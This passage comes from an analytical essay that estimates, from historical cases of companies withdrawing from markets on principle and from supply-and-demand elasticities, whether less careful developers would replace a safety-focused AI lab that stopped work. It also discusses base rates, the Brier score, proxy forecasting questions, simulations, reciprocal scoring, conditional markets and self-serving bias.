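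Palantir also brought Claude into Maven. Anthropic, a safety-focused lab, therefore helped do work that Google had given up on principle, and then lost that work over limits it had set itself. The companies that take over such work need not all be less careful than the one that left, at least in the long run.

### Google's search service in China

Google launched a censored search service for mainland China, google.cn, in 2006. In January 2010 it reported a cyberattack from China that had partly targeted the email accounts of human rights activists, and said it was no longer willing to censor its results. On 22 March it began redirecting google.cn visitors to its uncensored Hong Kong site, which the Chinese government could filter itself.

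The market data are better for this case than for most withdrawals. According to the research firm Analysys International, Google's share of Chinese search revenue fell from 35.6% in the last quarter of 2009 to 19.6% a year later. The share of Baidu, the largest Chinese search engine, rose from 58.4% to 75.5%. Baidu's revenue grew by 78% in 2010, to 7.9 billion yuan.

Google lost 16.0 percentage points and Baidu gained 17.1, so Baidu must also have taken some share from smaller rivals. Under the proportional rule for diversion, Baidu would have received 58.4 ÷ 64.4, or about 91%, of what Google lost, which is only 14.5 points. The extra gain suggests that Google's users saw Baidu as a closer substitute than its market share implied, but Baidu might have gained some share anyway. Google kept almost a fifth of the market in the first year, partly because people could still reach the Hong Kong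 site.

In a 2008 comparison of search engines in China, Nart Villeneuve of the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that Baidu censored more than Google did. Baidu should be compared with the censored service that Google would have had to keep running, because the government would not have let Google run an uncensored one on the mainland. Baidu was a worse replacement for that service, but the difference was much smaller than the difference between Baidu and Google's American site.

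Google later considered returning to China. In 2018 journalists revealed that it was developing a censored search app for the country, and the following year Google told Congress that it had ended the project. By then Baidu had dominated the Chinese search market for years, so a company that leaves a market on principle may find it hard to return.

### Facial recognition for the police

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three companies restricted their facial recognition products within four days. IBM announced on 8 June that it had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software. Amazon barred police from using the face-matching feature of its Rekognition service for a year, and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it.

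The withdrawals may have left competitors little business to take over. Microsoft said it had not sold facial recognition to American police, and CNBC reported that IBM's product earned little money. Amazon never published a list of its police customers. The best known, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying about $7 a month for its searches in 2019, according to The Washington Post.

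Police departments could still buy from specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI. The New York Times reported in January 2020 that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using Clearview within the past year, and in August Clearview's chief executive put the total at over 2,400. Much of this apparent growth may come from different ways of counting rather than rapid replacement, because a list BuzzFeed News obtained in February already included more than 2,200 organisations, some of which had only tried the product. The figures also don't measure how many departments would otherwise have chosen Amazon, IBM or Microsoft.

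Clearview's product compares a face with billions of photographs that the company copied from websites without permission, whereas Washington County used Rekognition to search its own jail photographs. A department that switched from Rekognition to Clearview would clearly have adopted a more intrusive product, but one that switched to NEC or Idemia might not have.

The companies also hoped to influence the law. Boston banned its city government from using facial recognition later that month, and Portland, Oregon, did so in September. But San Francisco had passed a ban a year before the companies acted, and the protests could explain the later bans equally well. Five years later, Congress had still not passed the law Microsoft asked for.

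### Scoring the cases

A gap counts as filled in the table if other suppliers took over most of the lost work within two years. "Worse terms" refers only to the issue that caused the departure. The three facial recognition companies share a row because they responded to the same events in the same week, so counting them separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is. With only four cases, a frequency computed from the table alone would mean little.

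| Case | Was the gap filled? | By whom? | How soon? | On worse terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Yes, for this customer | OpenAI, xAI and others; their shares are unknown | Hours for a deal, about seven months for a full switch | OpenAI: weaker written limit on weapons, partly similar limit on surveillance; others unknown |
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Yes | Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft | At most nine months after the contract ended | Probably, but full terms unknown |
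| Google search in mainland China, 2010 | Yes, for the share Google lost | Mainly Baidu | Within nine months | Yes, somewhat more censorship |
| IBM, Amazon and Microsoft, police facial recognition, 2020 | Unknown | Possibly Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia | Unknown, though alternatives were already on sale | Yes where Clearview was the replacement; otherwise unknown |

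## Cases from other industries and what they imply as a base rate

A forecaster has to look beyond the four technology cases to other industries to get a useful frequency. Fossil fuel producers have argued for decades that if they don't supply the coal or oil, someone else will. Judges have ruled on this argument, and economists have estimated to what extent it is true.

### Coal in court

In 2010 the Bureau of Land Management (BLM), which leases out coal on US federal land, was considering four new leases at two mines in Wyoming. Without them, the mines, which produced about a fifth of the country's coal, would have closed when their existing reserves ran out. BLM reasoned that refusing the leases would not reduce carbon emissions, because other producers would supply the same amount of coal. It added that this coal would probably cost more and be "less environmentally compliant". This argument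 parallels the claim that less careful developers would replace a safety-focused AI lab.

Environmental groups sued BLM and won in the Tenth Circuit in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The judges found no evidence that other mines could easily supply the missing 230 million tons a year, or do so at a comparable price. They also called it irrational to assume that other mines would fully replace the coal, because power companies would burn less coal if the replacement cost more. In a government forecast that BLM had relied on, coal consumption was 16% lower in a scenario where high costs raised the delivered price by 52%.

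The judges rejected only the claim that other mines would replace all of the coal. They might have accepted a well-supported estimate of 90%. They ordered the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) to redo its analysis but left the leases in place. BLM (2018) reported in a draft reassessment that mining was under way on all three leases it had sold.

The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) heard a similar argument in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning*. Gloucester Resources wanted to open the Rocky Hill mine in New South Wales to produce coking coal, which is used to make steel. Its economist argued that if Australian mines did not meet demand, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia, and that emissions might then rise because Australian mines operate to some of the highest environmental standards in the world.

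Chief Judge Brian Preston found no proof of this. Experts for both sides agreed that other Australian mines, already open or approved, could meet the demand. Preston also thought it uncertain that India or Indonesia would approve a new mine, since they might follow Australia's example and refuse. The court had no evidence about prices, which would affect how much coal other mines sold.

Preston's first reason is more about who would replace the mine than whether anyone would. If other Australian mines could supply all the coal, the replacement share r could be close to 1, but the successors would be no worse than Rocky Hill. The replacement claim would then be false because its second part requires the successors to be worse. Preston did not explain how emissions would fall if steelmakers burned the same amount of coal from a different Australian mine.

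The judge also saw a logical flaw in the argument, because an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable when a hypothetical other mine might cause it too. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case* calls the company's argument the "drug dealers defence". The judge's objection is to using the replacement claim as an excuse. It would apply even if replacement were certain, so it can't help a forecaster estimate the probability.

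In both cases, the judges refused to assume replacement when it was asserted without enough evidence, so neither ruling shows that replacement is rare. Other judges have been more willing to assume it, and according to Mondaq, courts had accepted the argument in earlier Australian cases. Preston would also have refused the mine for its planning, visual and social impacts alone.

### The replacement share from supply and demand

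If economists know how strongly buyers and sellers respond to price, they can estimate how much of a lost supply other producers would replace. An elasticity measures this response as the percentage change in quantity when the price rises by 1%. Let η be the supply elasticity of the other producers and ε the demand elasticity, which is negative because people buy less when the price rises.

Suppose a small producer leaves, taking 1% of total supply with it, and the price rises by g percent until supply matches demand again. Other producers add about ηg percent of total supply, and buyers cut their purchases by |ε|g percent. Together these have to close the gap:

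ηg + |ε|g = 1, so g = 1 ÷ (η + |ε|)

The replacement share is the part that other producers supply:

r = ηg = η ÷ (η + |ε|)

With a supply elasticity of 0.6 and a demand elasticity of −0.4, removing 1% of supply raises the price by 1%. Other producers then replace 60% of the missing supply and buyers do without the other 40%, so r is 60%. It reaches 100% only if buyers ignore the price completely or other producers can expand without limit at the current price.

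The forecast in the BLM case implies a demand elasticity for coal of about −0.4, so the example is fairly realistic on the demand side. But the Wyoming mines were not small producers. If a fifth of supply disappears and the elasticities stay at 0.6 and −0.4, the price rises by 25% and r is slightly lower, at 57%.

*Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) collects published long-run elasticities for oil. The average is 0.42 for supply, from nine studies, and −0.33 for demand, from 21. These averages give an r of 56%. The researchers also drew pairs of estimates at random 10,000 times, which gave a mean r of 57%. Pairing the highest supply elasticity with the weakest demand response gives 82%, and the opposite pairing gives 32%.

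Other estimates are similar. Researchers at the Stockholm Environment Institute calculated that each barrel of American oil left undeveloped cuts world consumption by about half a barrel, according to DeSmog's *'Keep It In the Ground' Approach to Fossil Fuels* (2018). Gerarden, Reeder and Stock modelled an extra charge on coal from federal land. In their model, mines on other land would replace only part of the lost federal output, because power companies would switch partly to gas and renewables.

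All of these figures come from models. As Prest and colleagues point out, nobody can observe which wells elsewhere pump more because one in New Mexico closed. Anyone forecasting the effects of an AI lab's exit has the same problem, but lacks the decades of price data that the economists have.

The risk ratio k is also easier to estimate for oil. A barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kg of lifecycle greenhouse gas emissions, compared with a world average of 520 kg. If oil sands producers extract one barrel less and others replace 57% of it with average oil, emissions fall by 650 − 0.57 × 520, or about 350 kg. The dirtiest large sources are not much worse than the cleanest, because about three quarters of the emissions come from using the fuel, whoever produced it. Cutting supply therefore reduced emissions in nearly 99% of the researchers' simulations. An AI company and its successor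 could differ in risk by far more than two barrels of oil differ in emissions.

### What happens when a careful owner sells

Oil companies also sell fields that are still producing. The buyer takes over the whole operation, so these sales provide no evidence about whether anyone would replace a company that shut down, but they can show whether new owners are worse than the previous ones.

*Transferred Emissions*, a report for the Environmental Defense Fund by Malek, Baxter and colleagues, examined 2,995 sales of oil and gas assets from 2017 to 2021. In 298 of them, the seller had promised to end routine flaring (the burning of unwanted gas) and the buyer had not. More than twice as many sales moved assets away from companies with net-zero targets as towards them. These counts compare the promises companies had made by early 2022, even for sales made years earlier.

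The researchers examined what happened at the sites after three of the sales. The clearest deterioration was at Umuechem, a Nigerian oil field that Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold in January 2021. It had almost no routine flaring from 2013 until the sale, and about 4.1 million cubic feet a week afterwards. The buyer also planned to triple production, so part of the increase in flaring may have come from pumping more oil.

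The other two cases are weaker than the report's headings suggest. The data show no fundamental change in flaring at the wells Oasis Petroleum sold in the Delaware Basin, in Texas, although one heading describes flaring as significantly higher after the sale. Those wells were already flaring far more than their neighbours, and the new owner failed to improve while the rest of the basin cut its flaring rate by 38%. In the third case, Apache sold about 2,100 wells, 859 of them inactive, to Slant Operating. At Slant's usual pace, sealing those 859 would take more than 120 years, while Apache could seal the roughly 1,500 inactive wells it kept in about nine. But these are projections, and Slant had owned the wells for about a year or less.

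Across Nigeria, the new owners also appear to have a poor environmental record. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2023) cites data attributing 35% more oil spills to Nigerian companies than to international ones, though international companies may have sold their oldest and leakiest pipelines first. Climate Home News (2026) reports a World Bank finding that smaller local firms have been raising production without the expertise to prevent flaring. Shell told the outlet that it considers a buyer's environmental performance before a sale but does not monitor the assets afterwards.

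A much larger study, *Sustainability or Greenwashing* (Duchin, Gao and Xu, 2025), found no deterioration on average across 888 sales of polluting American factories between 2000 and 2020. It compared the change in pollution at the factories that were sold with the change over the same period at factories that were not. This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affected both groups, such as new regulations. The study measured pollution by the quantity of toxic releases each factory reported to the Environmental Protection Agency.

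The buyers looked like less careful owners. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than the sellers to be privately held and 4.7 points less likely to have an environmental and social rating. Yet pollution at the factories they bought changed no differently than at the others. In an earlier draft, Duchin and colleagues also checked whether pollution had shifted to the companies' other factories, and found that the combined pollution of buyers and sellers stayed about the same.

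The researchers present this as evidence of greenwashing, since the sellers improved their ratings without any benefit to the environment. For the replacement claim, the same result suggests a k close to 1, because buyers under less pressure to be careful ran the factories about as cleanly as the sellers had. But one working-paper version by Duchin and colleagues reported that pollution per employee rose after a sale, which would put k somewhat above 1 if the number of employees is a good measure of activity.

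This may not apply to AI, for two reasons. First, the same federal law limited toxic releases before and after each sale, but few binding rules would hold an AI lab's successors to its standards. Second, the buyers were often suppliers or partners of the sellers, so the sellers may have kept some influence over how the factories ran.

In the same study, when environmental pressure on a company rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it would sell a polluting factory rose by 54%, while the chance that it would close the factory or clean it up rose by only 9 to 31%. An AI lab that wanted to get out of a dangerous business might likewise prefer selling to closing, and its models and staff could then pass to the buyer intact.

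### Carmakers in Russia

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most Western, Japanese and South Korean carmakers stopped production and deliveries there, and many later sold their Russian factories. Renault handed its controlling stake in AvtoVAZ, which makes Ladas, to a Russian state institute for a symbolic price. Renault also transferred its Moscow factory to the city, which began using it to assemble cars based on a Chinese model.

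Russians bought roughly 1.6 million new cars in 2021, fewer than 700,000 in 2022, about a million in 2023 and nearly 1.6 million in 2024. The brands that left Russia had held about two thirds of the market, nearly 1.1 million cars a year. Sales in 2023 were still 600,000 below those in 2021, so other brands could have replaced less than half of the lost sales by then. By 2024 they had replaced nearly all of them. Most of the replacements were Chinese brands, which went from less than a tenth of the market to more than half.

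These figures probably make replacement look slower than it was, because the war and sanctions would have reduced car sales even if every company had stayed. They also come from a mass exit. If only Renault had left, Hyundai and Volkswagen could have supplied its customers within months. Replacement is therefore likely to be slower if several AI labs stop together than if only one does.

Some of the new cars were less safe at first. In June 2022, AvtoVAZ restarted production with a Lada that had no airbags or anti-lock brakes, after the government relaxed safety rules because parts were unavailable. There is less reason to think the Chinese cars were more dangerous than the ones they replaced.

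### Arms exports

The best evidence on arms exports comes from a few individual cases, and it is mixed. For years the United States refused to sell armed drones to most Middle Eastern governments. China sold its own to several of them, including Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with fewer conditions on their use. The Chinese drones were imperfect substitutes, and Jordan put some of them up for sale in 2019.

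The result was different when Germany stopped approving arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in October 2018. Britain had been hoping to sell the kingdom 48 Typhoon fighter jets, which contain German parts. Germany blocked the sale until January 2024, and in those five years no other country sold Saudi Arabia a comparable fleet.

The difference seems to lie in who else could make the product. China already had an armed drone to sell, while only a few countries make advanced fighters, and Germany could veto one of the main candidates. A frontier AI lab has no such veto over its rivals, though a company that makes essential chips or chipmaking machines might.

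### Turning cases into a base rate

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a reference class. To calculate one, a forecaster first has to decide which cases belong, and should write down the rules before looking at the results. Here are four reasonable rules:

- A supplier stopped serving, or refused to serve, a customer who still wanted the product.
- Its reason was principle or policy, and not simply poor sales.
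- Enough evidence exists to judge whether others took over most of the lost business within two years.
- Events with one common cause count once.

Six cases qualify, and in five of them others filled the gap: Anthropic's break with the Pentagon, Google's exits from Project Maven and from its Chinese search service, the Russian car market, and American drones. In the Russian car market, they did so only just within the two years. In the sixth case, the Saudi order for Typhoons, nobody filled the gap. Police facial recognition fails the third rule because nobody knows how much business the companies gave up. Sales of oil fields and factories fail the first rule because the operation never stopped.

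Five out of six is 83%, but six cases can't support such a precise figure. Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious one. If s out of n past cases had a given outcome, the rule puts the probability that the next case will have it at

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every underlying frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely before seeing any cases. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no cases it gives 50%, and even an unbroken run of successes never gives 100%. For five successes in six cases, it gives 6 ÷ 8, or 75%.

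Other defensible rules give different answers:

| Which cases count | Filled | Total | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 5 | 6 | 75% |
| Technology companies only | 3 | 3 | 80% |
| All six, plus facial recognition as an unfilled gap | 5 | 7 | 67% |
| Only suppliers that left freely, without expulsion or sanctions | 3 | 4 | 67% |
| All six, but others must replace at least 80% | 4 | 6 | 63% |

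The last row uses the threshold from the forecasting question about Anthropic. Only the Russian car market changes category with that threshold, although nobody has precisely measured the replacement share for the drones either.

These estimates are only for P(filled). The full replacement claim also requires the successor to be worse, which was at least probably true for Maven, Chinese search and the drones. That gives 4 ÷ 8, or 50%. The evidence is mixed for the Pentagon and the Russian cars, and counting both as worse brings the estimate back up to 75%. The judgements about these two cases therefore affect the estimate more than the choice between the rules in the table.

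### Weighting the cases by similarity

The six cases are not equally relevant to a frontier lab. A forecaster can give each one a weight between 0 and 1 for how much it resembles the event in question, then use the weighted totals in Laplace's rule. Suppose the Pentagon case gets 0.5, Maven and Chinese search 0.4 each, the Russian cars 0.3, and the two arms cases 0.2 each. The filled cases add up to 1.8 and all six to 2.0, so the estimate is

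(1.8 + 1) ÷ (2.0 + 2) = 70%

The six cases now count as much as two perfectly relevant ones. Laplace's rule adds two imaginary cases, so half of the weight in the estimate is on the starting assumption of 50%.

The weights are subjective, but they make little difference here. Someone who thinks AI depends on scarce components as the Typhoon does might double that case's weight to 0.4, which lowers the estimate only to 67%. The choice of cases and how they are scored deserve more attention than the exact weights.

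### Gaps that nobody recorded

All six cases are well known, and people tend to remember a withdrawal when something dramatic follows. Reporters wrote about OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's expulsion. If a company turns down a contract and the customer gives up on the project, reporters may not cover it. A list of famous withdrawals is therefore likely to include too many cases in which another company replaced the one that withdrew.

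Odds give a simple way to correct for records that include filled gaps more often than empty ones. An estimate of 75% equals odds of three to one. If a filled gap is three times as likely as an empty one to appear in the records, the true odds are a third of that, or one to one, and the probability falls to 50%. If a filled gap is only one and a half times as likely to appear, the true odds are two to one and the probability falls to 67%. The size of the bias is a guess, but it could change the estimate more than all the choices in the table.

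The bias might also run the other way in some industries. Germany's veto attracted attention partly because it worked, but when a company quietly declines a contract and the next bidder wins it, the replacement usually goes unreported.

Research on polluting assets shows how much the choice of cases can affect a base rate. Malek and colleagues picked their three oil and gas cases from sales they already considered risky, and they warn that the cases are not representative. In all three, the new owners seemed to be worse. Duchin and colleagues started from all the factory sales they could find and saw no difference on average. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies cover different kinds of pollution, but a forecaster who had read only the case studies would have been much too confident that new owners are worse.

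The remedy is to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. Researchers at Yale compiled a list of more than 1,000 companies that cut back or ended their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Someone could draw 50 of them at random and find out who, if anyone, took over their customers. This would take a few weeks and produce a far better base rate than six famous stories, at least for Russia.

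Until someone does that, about 65% is a fair starting point for P(filled) over two years, and anything from 50 to 80% is defensible. This is lower than the 75% from the simple count, mainly because that count leaves out gaps that stayed empty.

### How frontier AI differs from a commodity

The fuel formula assumes that one producer's output is as good as another's. If the absent lab has the best model, r will be lower than the formula implies until a rival catches up.

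AI suppliers also respond to price much more in the long run than in the short run. If the supply elasticity is 0.1 while every chip is in use, and the demand elasticity is −0.5, r is 17%. After companies have had time to build data centres, the supply elasticity might be 3, which would raise r to 86%. These elasticities are invented, but the gap shows why a two-year base rate should not be used to estimate r over two months.

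When a lab closes, its chips and researchers become available to rivals, whereas a closed mine's coal stays in the ground. The fuel formula omits this difference, so it could underestimate r for a lab. A lab that kept its chips for safety research would be more like the mine. The formula also omits what rivals learn from a leading lab. They would stop learning from it if it closed, which could lower r.

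The largest difference between oil and AI is that every ton of carbon adds a little to global warming, so cutting oil production by a barrel still helps when other producers replace 57% of it. If a single sufficiently dangerous AI model is enough for a catastrophe, a safety-focused lab's exit may bring no such benefit, even if less careful developers replace only part of its work.

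## Calibrating a forecast that can never be checked directly

The base rate of about 65% for P(filled) depends on the choice of cases, and the estimates of k depend even more on judgement. Unlike weather forecasters, who can check their judgement every morning, a person who forecasts what would follow Anthropic's exit will probably never learn whether they were right, so they have to look for less direct tests.

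### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy for a probability forecast is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives a 65% chance that rivals will fill a gap. The score is 0.35², or 0.1225, if they do, and 0.65², or 0.4225, if they don't. A forecaster who really believes 65% therefore expects a score of

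0.65 × 0.1225 + 0.35 × 0.4225 = 0.2275

Exaggerating to 90% would raise the expected score to 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81, or 0.29. An honest report is best for any belief q, because the expected score for reporting p is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its slope with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

It takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a slightly worse one. Suppose certain events happen 70% of the time, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. The better forecaster gets the better score only if more than 65% of the events in the sample happen. With about 230 questions, the chance of that is 95%.

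The forecasting question about Anthropic is void if the company keeps training, so a forecaster could answer 95% or 5% and never be penalized for being wrong.

### Questions that do resolve

Forecasters can practise on smaller events that depend on some of the same things. Here are three for 2027:

- Take the first publicly reported case in 2027 in which a customer ends a contract with Anthropic, Google or OpenAI because the developer refused to lift a restriction on use. Within 90 days, will another developer have announced an agreement to supply that customer for the same purpose?
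- Take the first model in 2027 that one of these three companies withholds from general release because of its hacking ability, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has tested. Within six months of the model's announcement, will another developer have put on general sale a model that does at least as well in the same tests?
- By 31 March 2027, will Google, Meta or OpenAI have announced a delay of at least four weeks in training a frontier model, for safety reasons?

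The question about the contract helps estimate P(filled), the one about the withheld model helps estimate the catch-up lag, and the one about the delay helps show whether rivals respond to Anthropic's own pause. Exact wording prevents later arguments about the answers. For example, OpenAI released a somewhat weaker model 16 days after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, and people could have argued for months over whether the two were "similar".

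The answers are also evidence about the replacement claim, though usually weak evidence. Suppose the contract question has an 80% chance of a yes if the claim is true and a 60% chance if it is false. After a yes, a forecaster who started at 50% should move to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 57%

Three independent answers of this strength would bring the estimate to about 70%. In practice, the answers would share causes, such as a shortage of chips, so together they would justify a smaller change.

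Tetlock and colleagues (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, warn that feedback on such risks comes slowly and that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Both problems apply here. A lab that loses a contract keeps its staff and chips, so a person who predicts contracts well may still misjudge what would happen if the lab closed. Proxies also provide little information about k, because forecasters can easily see which supplier a customer switches to but not that supplier's chance of causing a catastrophe. Three questions are also far fewer than 230, although forecasters could write dozens more about resignations, cut-offs and data-centre leases.

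### Rerunning a simulated history

Researchers can check claims about what would have happened in a computer simulation by running it once, returning to an earlier point, changing one thing and running it again. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, built its FOCUS programme around this idea. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that organisations constantly draw lessons from such claims, but little research had measured how accurate they are. Hundreds of people made predictions about complex simulations. IARPA reports that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its public summary gives no accuracy figures.

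*A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'* (Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) describes how one IARPA-funded group worked in a counterfactual forecasting competition, probably part of FOCUS. Participants trained on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi. In teams of three, they then spent 12 hours over six days on 18 questions about three changes to completed games. They studied what had happened, looked for similar cases, wrote down at least five causes and their likely effects, made a forecast, and revised it after discussing their disagreements.

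The researchers compared ways of combining the three members' answers. Including each person's earlier forecasts as well as their final one lowered the error score by 0.0066 compared with an unweighted average. Giving more weight to members who had been more accurate about the factual outcomes raised it by 0.0019. These differences are tiny, and the researchers report no margins of error. If the second result is real, it weakens the case for stand-in questions, because the people who best predict actual events are not always the best at predicting alternatives.

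*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) is a newer version of the experiment with AI models as the forecasters. It uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete for territory and technology. The models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predicted its later state. The researchers also copied the saved game, switched one civilisation's government to a republic or gave it 500 gold, and let the altered game continue. Each of the nine models in the main comparison made forecasts that were closer, on average, to the altered outcome when it knew about the change.

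Even so, the forecasts were not very good. On yes-or-no questions, the nine models had average Brier scores from 0.220 to 0.313, so the weakest did worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.169 without any change to the game and 0.360 with the switch to a republic. On numerical questions, ten human volunteers did no better than if they had spread their probability evenly over the possible answers.

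Lee and colleagues also suggest restarting the same game many times with different random events. If rivals filled a gap in 620 of 1,000 reruns, the best forecast would be 62%, and researchers could score forecasters against that figure instead of a single outcome. Researchers could build such a simulation of the AI industry, remove the most careful lab in half of the runs, and ask forecasters to predict how the outcomes would differ.

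But a good score would show only that a forecaster understood the simulation. Its designers would have to decide how fast rivals can expand and whether they relax when a competitor leaves, and people disagree about both. Lee and colleagues note a similar limit in Freeciv, where the computer players follow fixed rules, so skill there may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

### Predicting other forecasters

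Reciprocal scoring is a way to reward forecasters on questions that have no observable answer. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If everyone expects the other team to work hard and report honestly, the best way to predict its median is to work out the most accurate answer. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) sets out the theory and reports two studies that tested it.

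The method can fail if none of the forecasters does serious work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting deaths from pandemics over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that at least one participant always does the serious work, and expects such work to lead to the same answer, the others have to do it too if they want to win.

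In the first study, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten things that would be known by the end of the month, including the oil price and the temperature in New York. The researchers promised one group prizes for accuracy (ordinary scoring) and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments (reciprocal scoring). A third group could win prizes only by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 with ordinary scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 with the lottery. So for best guesses, reciprocal scoring worked about as well as checking against reality. It did slightly worse when the researchers scored people's full ranges (−0.51 against −0.61), which matters for a subject as uncertain as the replacement claim.

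For the second study, in summer 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 11 policies and two combinations of policies would change the number of American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of their rankings, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave less support to their top-ranked single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order.

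The forecasters also predicted total deaths without any new policy, and those predictions could be checked against the actual counts. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, but nearly 379,000 people died. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by late September. These misses show that even when two careful teams agree, both can be far too low.

On the replacement question, good forecasters may all have absorbed the same conventional wisdom about competition, and reciprocal scoring would then reward them for repeating it. It also discourages people from using private knowledge. A forecaster who knew that half of Anthropic's researchers would refuse to join a rival would score better by ignoring this if the other team didn't know it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams, since somebody on the other side will probably find the same information. If each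 person had a 10% chance of finding it, a team of 50 would miss it only 0.5% of the time. This helps when the information is in an obscure article, but not when it is a company secret.

### Why a conditional market can mislead

In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay a dollar if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. In a conditional market, trades count only if some condition is met, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. A conditional market seems natural for this forecast. Tickets would pay if rivals filled Anthropic's place, and all trades would be void unless Anthropic stopped.

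The trouble is that Anthropic would be more likely to stop in some circumstances than in others, and those circumstances would also affect its rivals. Statisticians call this confounding. Suppose the chance of a serious AI accident next year is 10%, with these consequences:

| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that Anthropic then stops | 50% | 5% |
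| Chance that rivals then fill the gap | 30% | 80% |

Anthropic stops after an accident with a probability of 0.10 × 0.50, or 5%, and without one with a probability of 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%. More than half of the worlds in which it stops are therefore worlds with an accident, where frightened governments hold rivals back. A market with perfectly informed traders would set the price at

(0.05 × 0.30 + 0.045 × 0.80) ÷ 0.095 ≈ 54%

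If Anthropic simply decided to stop today, the accident would still have only a 10% chance, and the probability that rivals fill the gap would be

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 75%

An executive who read the market price as the effect of stopping would underestimate that effect by 21 percentage points. The executive could instead overestimate it if Anthropic were most likely to stop after falling far behind, because the price would then mostly reflect worlds in which rivals had already taken its customers.

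Karger and colleagues give an example from the pandemic. A forecaster convinced that masks save lives might still predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are most likely to impose mandates in severe outbreaks. It is easy to misread such a forecast as a claim that mandates cause deaths. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that regularly covers prediction markets, admits that the blog missed this argument until the paper came out.

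The wording of the forecasting question about Anthropic removes only some of the confounding, because an accident could still frighten Anthropic into stopping by choice. Karger and colleagues address this by having forecasters assume that the change happens immediately and everything else stays the same. A market can't settle bets on an imaginary event, so this approach needs reciprocal scoring or a simulation. Making a decision by lottery would also make the condition independent of everything else. A lab could do this for small decisions, such as which of two similar contracts to decline, but nobody is likely to decide whether to close a company this way.

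Conditional markets also give traders little reason to do research. In the example, the organiser would refund every trade about 90% of the time.

### Who gains from which answer

Anthropic's staff and investors gain from a high estimate, because it lets them keep their shares and their work with a clear conscience. Critics may gain from a low one, since somebody who resigned and gave up a fortune would like to believe that leaving helped, and campaigners who ask researchers to leave need them to believe that it would help. People on either side can be sincere and still give more weight to the evidence that suits them.

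Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) showed this in an experiment, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. Pairs of students read the same documents from a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the injured plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both guessed what the judge would award. Plaintiffs guessed considerably higher than defendants, even though accurate guesses earned a bonus. The gap was much smaller when students learned which side they were on only after reading the documents. When they knew beforehand, 28% of the pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they didn't. Most of the bias from self-interest seems to have arisen while students were reading the evidence.

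Experts have the same weakness. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists for a study published in 2005. He found overconfidence and self-serving biases in how they reasoned about what might have happened, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). Neither study measures how far a large shareholding would shift a belief about AI, so nobody can subtract the bias from an insider's estimate. Averaging a lab's figure with its critics' doesn't solve this either, because the truth may not lie halfway between them.

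Forecasters can make the bias harder to act on by writing their estimates down early, and the lawsuit experiment suggests doing so ideally before they know what they stand to gain. For a company whose staff already own shares, the next best time is before a particular decision. Before it sees a new model's test results or sales forecast, Anthropic's board could record its probability that less careful developers would replace the company, and the probability at which it would stop. The board would then have to explain any later change to either number.

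Outside forecasters help if they have no shares, job offers or public position to protect. AI systems are becoming plausible candidates. In a recent Metaculus Cup of about fifty questions, humans took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. But an AI forecaster built on Claude, Anthropic's own model, is hardly an outsider on whether Anthropic is replaceable, and neither is one built on a rival's model.

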